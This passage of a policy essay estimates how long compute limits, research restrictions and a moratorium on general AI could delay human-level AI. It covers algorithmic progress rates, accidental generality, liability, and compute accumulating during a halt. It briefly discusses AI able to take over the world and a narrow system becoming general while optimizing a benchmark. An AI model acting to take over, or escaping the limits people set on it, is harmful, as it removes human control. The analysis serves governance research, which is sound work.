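The rates are uncertain too. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold fall per year. Aguirre mentions a 2.5-fold fall for image recognition, and warns that a limit would not stay useful for very long if the same rate held for the most capable systems. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate of about sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) reports a range from threefold to 60-fold.

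| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until feasible, if the need is 100 times the limit | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The rate of progress affects the delay more than the level of the limit does. If progress is threefold a year, making the limit ten times stricter adds about two years, while slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year adds nearly eleven.

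These figures are for when human-level AI would become feasible under the limit. If nobody is trying to build it, it would arrive later, once someone built it by accident. With the illustrative accident rate of 0.1 a year, the median wait is 6.9 years, so human-level AI would typically arrive about 13 years after the limit took effect at the threefold rate, and about 24 years after at the slower one.

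The same sum can be run backwards to find how long a gap a 20-year ban requires. Suppose a government wants a 90% chance of 20 years without human-level AI, and its limit delays feasibility by 6.3 years. The chance of an accident in the other 13.7 years must then be no more than 10%:

e^(−13.7r) = 0.9, so r ≈ 0.008

That is a mean wait of 130 years. A government that relied on a fixed compute limit would therefore have to believe that narrow AI almost never becomes general by accident. If the compute needed fell only 1.5-fold a year, reaching feasibility would take 17 years, and a mean wait of 28 years would be enough.

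### Limiting research as well

A government could also try to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett concluded that caps on compute are unlikely to slow it dramatically, because researchers could have developed many past innovations with little compute.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and into the design of better AI chips. Their treaty encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the work doesn't advance general abilities.

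They are especially worried about sudden breakthroughs. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals about two years of progress at the threefold rate. At 1.5-fold a year, it would equal nearly five years. So the better the research limits work, the more the date depends on whether someone makes a rare, large discovery.

The transformer also shows how hard it is to rule that out. Its inventors were working on translation, and they trained it with far less compute than the treaty's threshold for approval. An official reading their proposal in 2017 would probably have seen it as a plan for a better translator and let them go ahead.

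But turning the discovery into a general model would have been much harder under the treaty. Any training run above 10^22 operations could use only methods from an approved list, and training GPT-3 took about 30 times that many. Researchers limited to small runs might also overlook methods that work best at large scale. So research limits would probably lengthen the gap, even if they can't prevent every discovery.

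Officials could also lower the compute limit as methods improve, which the treaty allows. If the limit fell as fast as the compute needed to train human-level AI, such AI would not become feasible under it. *The Closing Window* argues that officials can't keep lowering the limit indefinitely, because a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. At that point, a limit that still allowed ordinary computers would no longer delay feasibility.

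Existing AI may already be speeding up the research that would remain legal. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. The best public models of late 2026 can do far more, as METR's tests of software work show. A halt that began now would leave those models in use, so a rate of progress measured when people did most of the research could underestimate progress during the halt.

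### Whether narrow AI would stay narrow

Aguirre expects "Tool AI" to transform medicine, science and education without becoming AGI. Evidence from some narrow fields supports this, as chess programs and self-driving cars improved for many years without becoming AGI. Wood thinks a halt could last because people would lose interest in building superintelligence once they understood the danger and saw what more limited AI could do for them.

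Critics can answer that useful tools tend to become more general. Katja Grace argued in 2014 that there was probably no sharp line to stop at, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes one way narrow progress could quickly become broad. An advanced narrow system optimizing for a benchmark score might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while in use. The paper calls this possible rather than likely.

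Aguirre's own forecasts give the critics some support. In the chapter *At the threshold*, he listed abilities that the general AI systems of mid-2024 lacked and estimated what it would take to bring each up to human level. He gave an 80% chance that combining systems with known techniques would be enough for learning and memory, 85% for planning and 90% for acting towards goals. If he is right, a firm could cross the line by putting existing techniques together, without a new discovery, and customer demand for a better assistant might be reason enough to do it.

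Liability is meant to remove that reason. It wouldn't change the feasibility date, but it should reduce the yearly chance of an accident, because a firm that noticed its product becoming general and autonomous would have to weigh the extra sales against the risk of ruin. It would have less effect on a firm that hadn't noticed. If liability halved the illustrative rate from 0.1 to 0.05 a year, the median wait would double from about 7 years to about 14.

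The firm might not notice, because the line is hard to draw. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads scans and remembers what it learned from each patient. It is a medical application, which the treaty encourages, but a method for remembering new information is also something general AI has lacked. Scher and colleagues would have an international body settle such cases and monitor some of the research instead of banning it. That makes the line workable, but where it falls would depend on what officials think a method might lead to.

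How much Aguirre's proposal would delay human-level AI also depends on how the term is defined. An oracle that could answer any question as well as an expert would do nearly every cognitive task at a human level, but Aguirre would not count it as AGI because it doesn't act on its own. He also expects people to combine AI tools into larger systems under human supervision. If a broad enough collection of services counts as general AI, as Drexler argued, these systems could reach human level without breaking Aguirre's rules. His proposal might then prevent the autonomous systems he fears but do little to delay human-level AI in this wider sense.

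### Whether a halt would store up progress

The philosopher Toby Ord argued for a moratorium in an interview with Wiblin (2026). He prefers that word to "pause", because a pause suggests that work will resume automatically, while a moratorium stays in place until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He argues that nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the right to build it.

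Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the speed of scientific progress is 2038, though he can't rule out its arrival within months. If the median is right, such AI wouldn't have arrived during the first 12 years of a 20-year ban that began in 2026, so the ban would delay it by eight years if it arrived as soon as the ban ended. The delay would be longer if much of the work still had to be done after the ban, and shorter if an accident happened during it.

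Ord acknowledges that a moratorium could backfire, because computing power could accumulate while it lasted and many companies could gather just below the limit, ready to race if the moratorium were lifted.

A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) can be used to estimate how abrupt the later progress would be. Its authors assume that the world's computing power doubles every six months, and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. Research capacity therefore doubles every year. If the remaining work would have taken a years without a halt, and computing power keeps growing through a halt of h years, the work afterwards takes

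log₂(1 + (2^a − 1) / 2^h)

years. With two years of work remaining, the results are:

| Length of halt | Time to finish afterwards | Delay compared with no halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | None |
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 1.5 years |
| 6 years | 24 days | 4.1 years |

The halt still delays arrival, but by up to two years less than the halt lasts, and the last stage becomes far more sudden. The 24 days are too short to take literally, since a large training run can last for months. The model also covers a deliberate project that resumes after a halt. If human-level AI arrived by accident during the halt, its arrival would be less sudden if engineers had to add the missing abilities one product at a time, but could be just as sudden if only one ability was missing.

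Ord replies that governments could also restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. If computing power stopped growing during the halt, the remaining work would still take two years once the halt ended. The ban on better chip designs in MIRI's treaty would have some of this effect. But the more uses of narrow AI a ban allows, the more chips people will want to buy, so some computing power would probably accumulate anyway.

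Ord also thinks a long moratorium could get easier to maintain as people came to see it as normal and investors stopped betting that it would end. He gives the example of eugenics, saying that intellectuals between 1880 and 1920, who generally assumed that everyone would redesign future generations once they knew how, would be bewildered to learn that people gained the ability and chose not to use it. A similar norm could prevent deliberate attempts to build general AI for a very long time. It would be less effective at preventing someone from building it by accident, because people can only refuse to build something if they recognise it.
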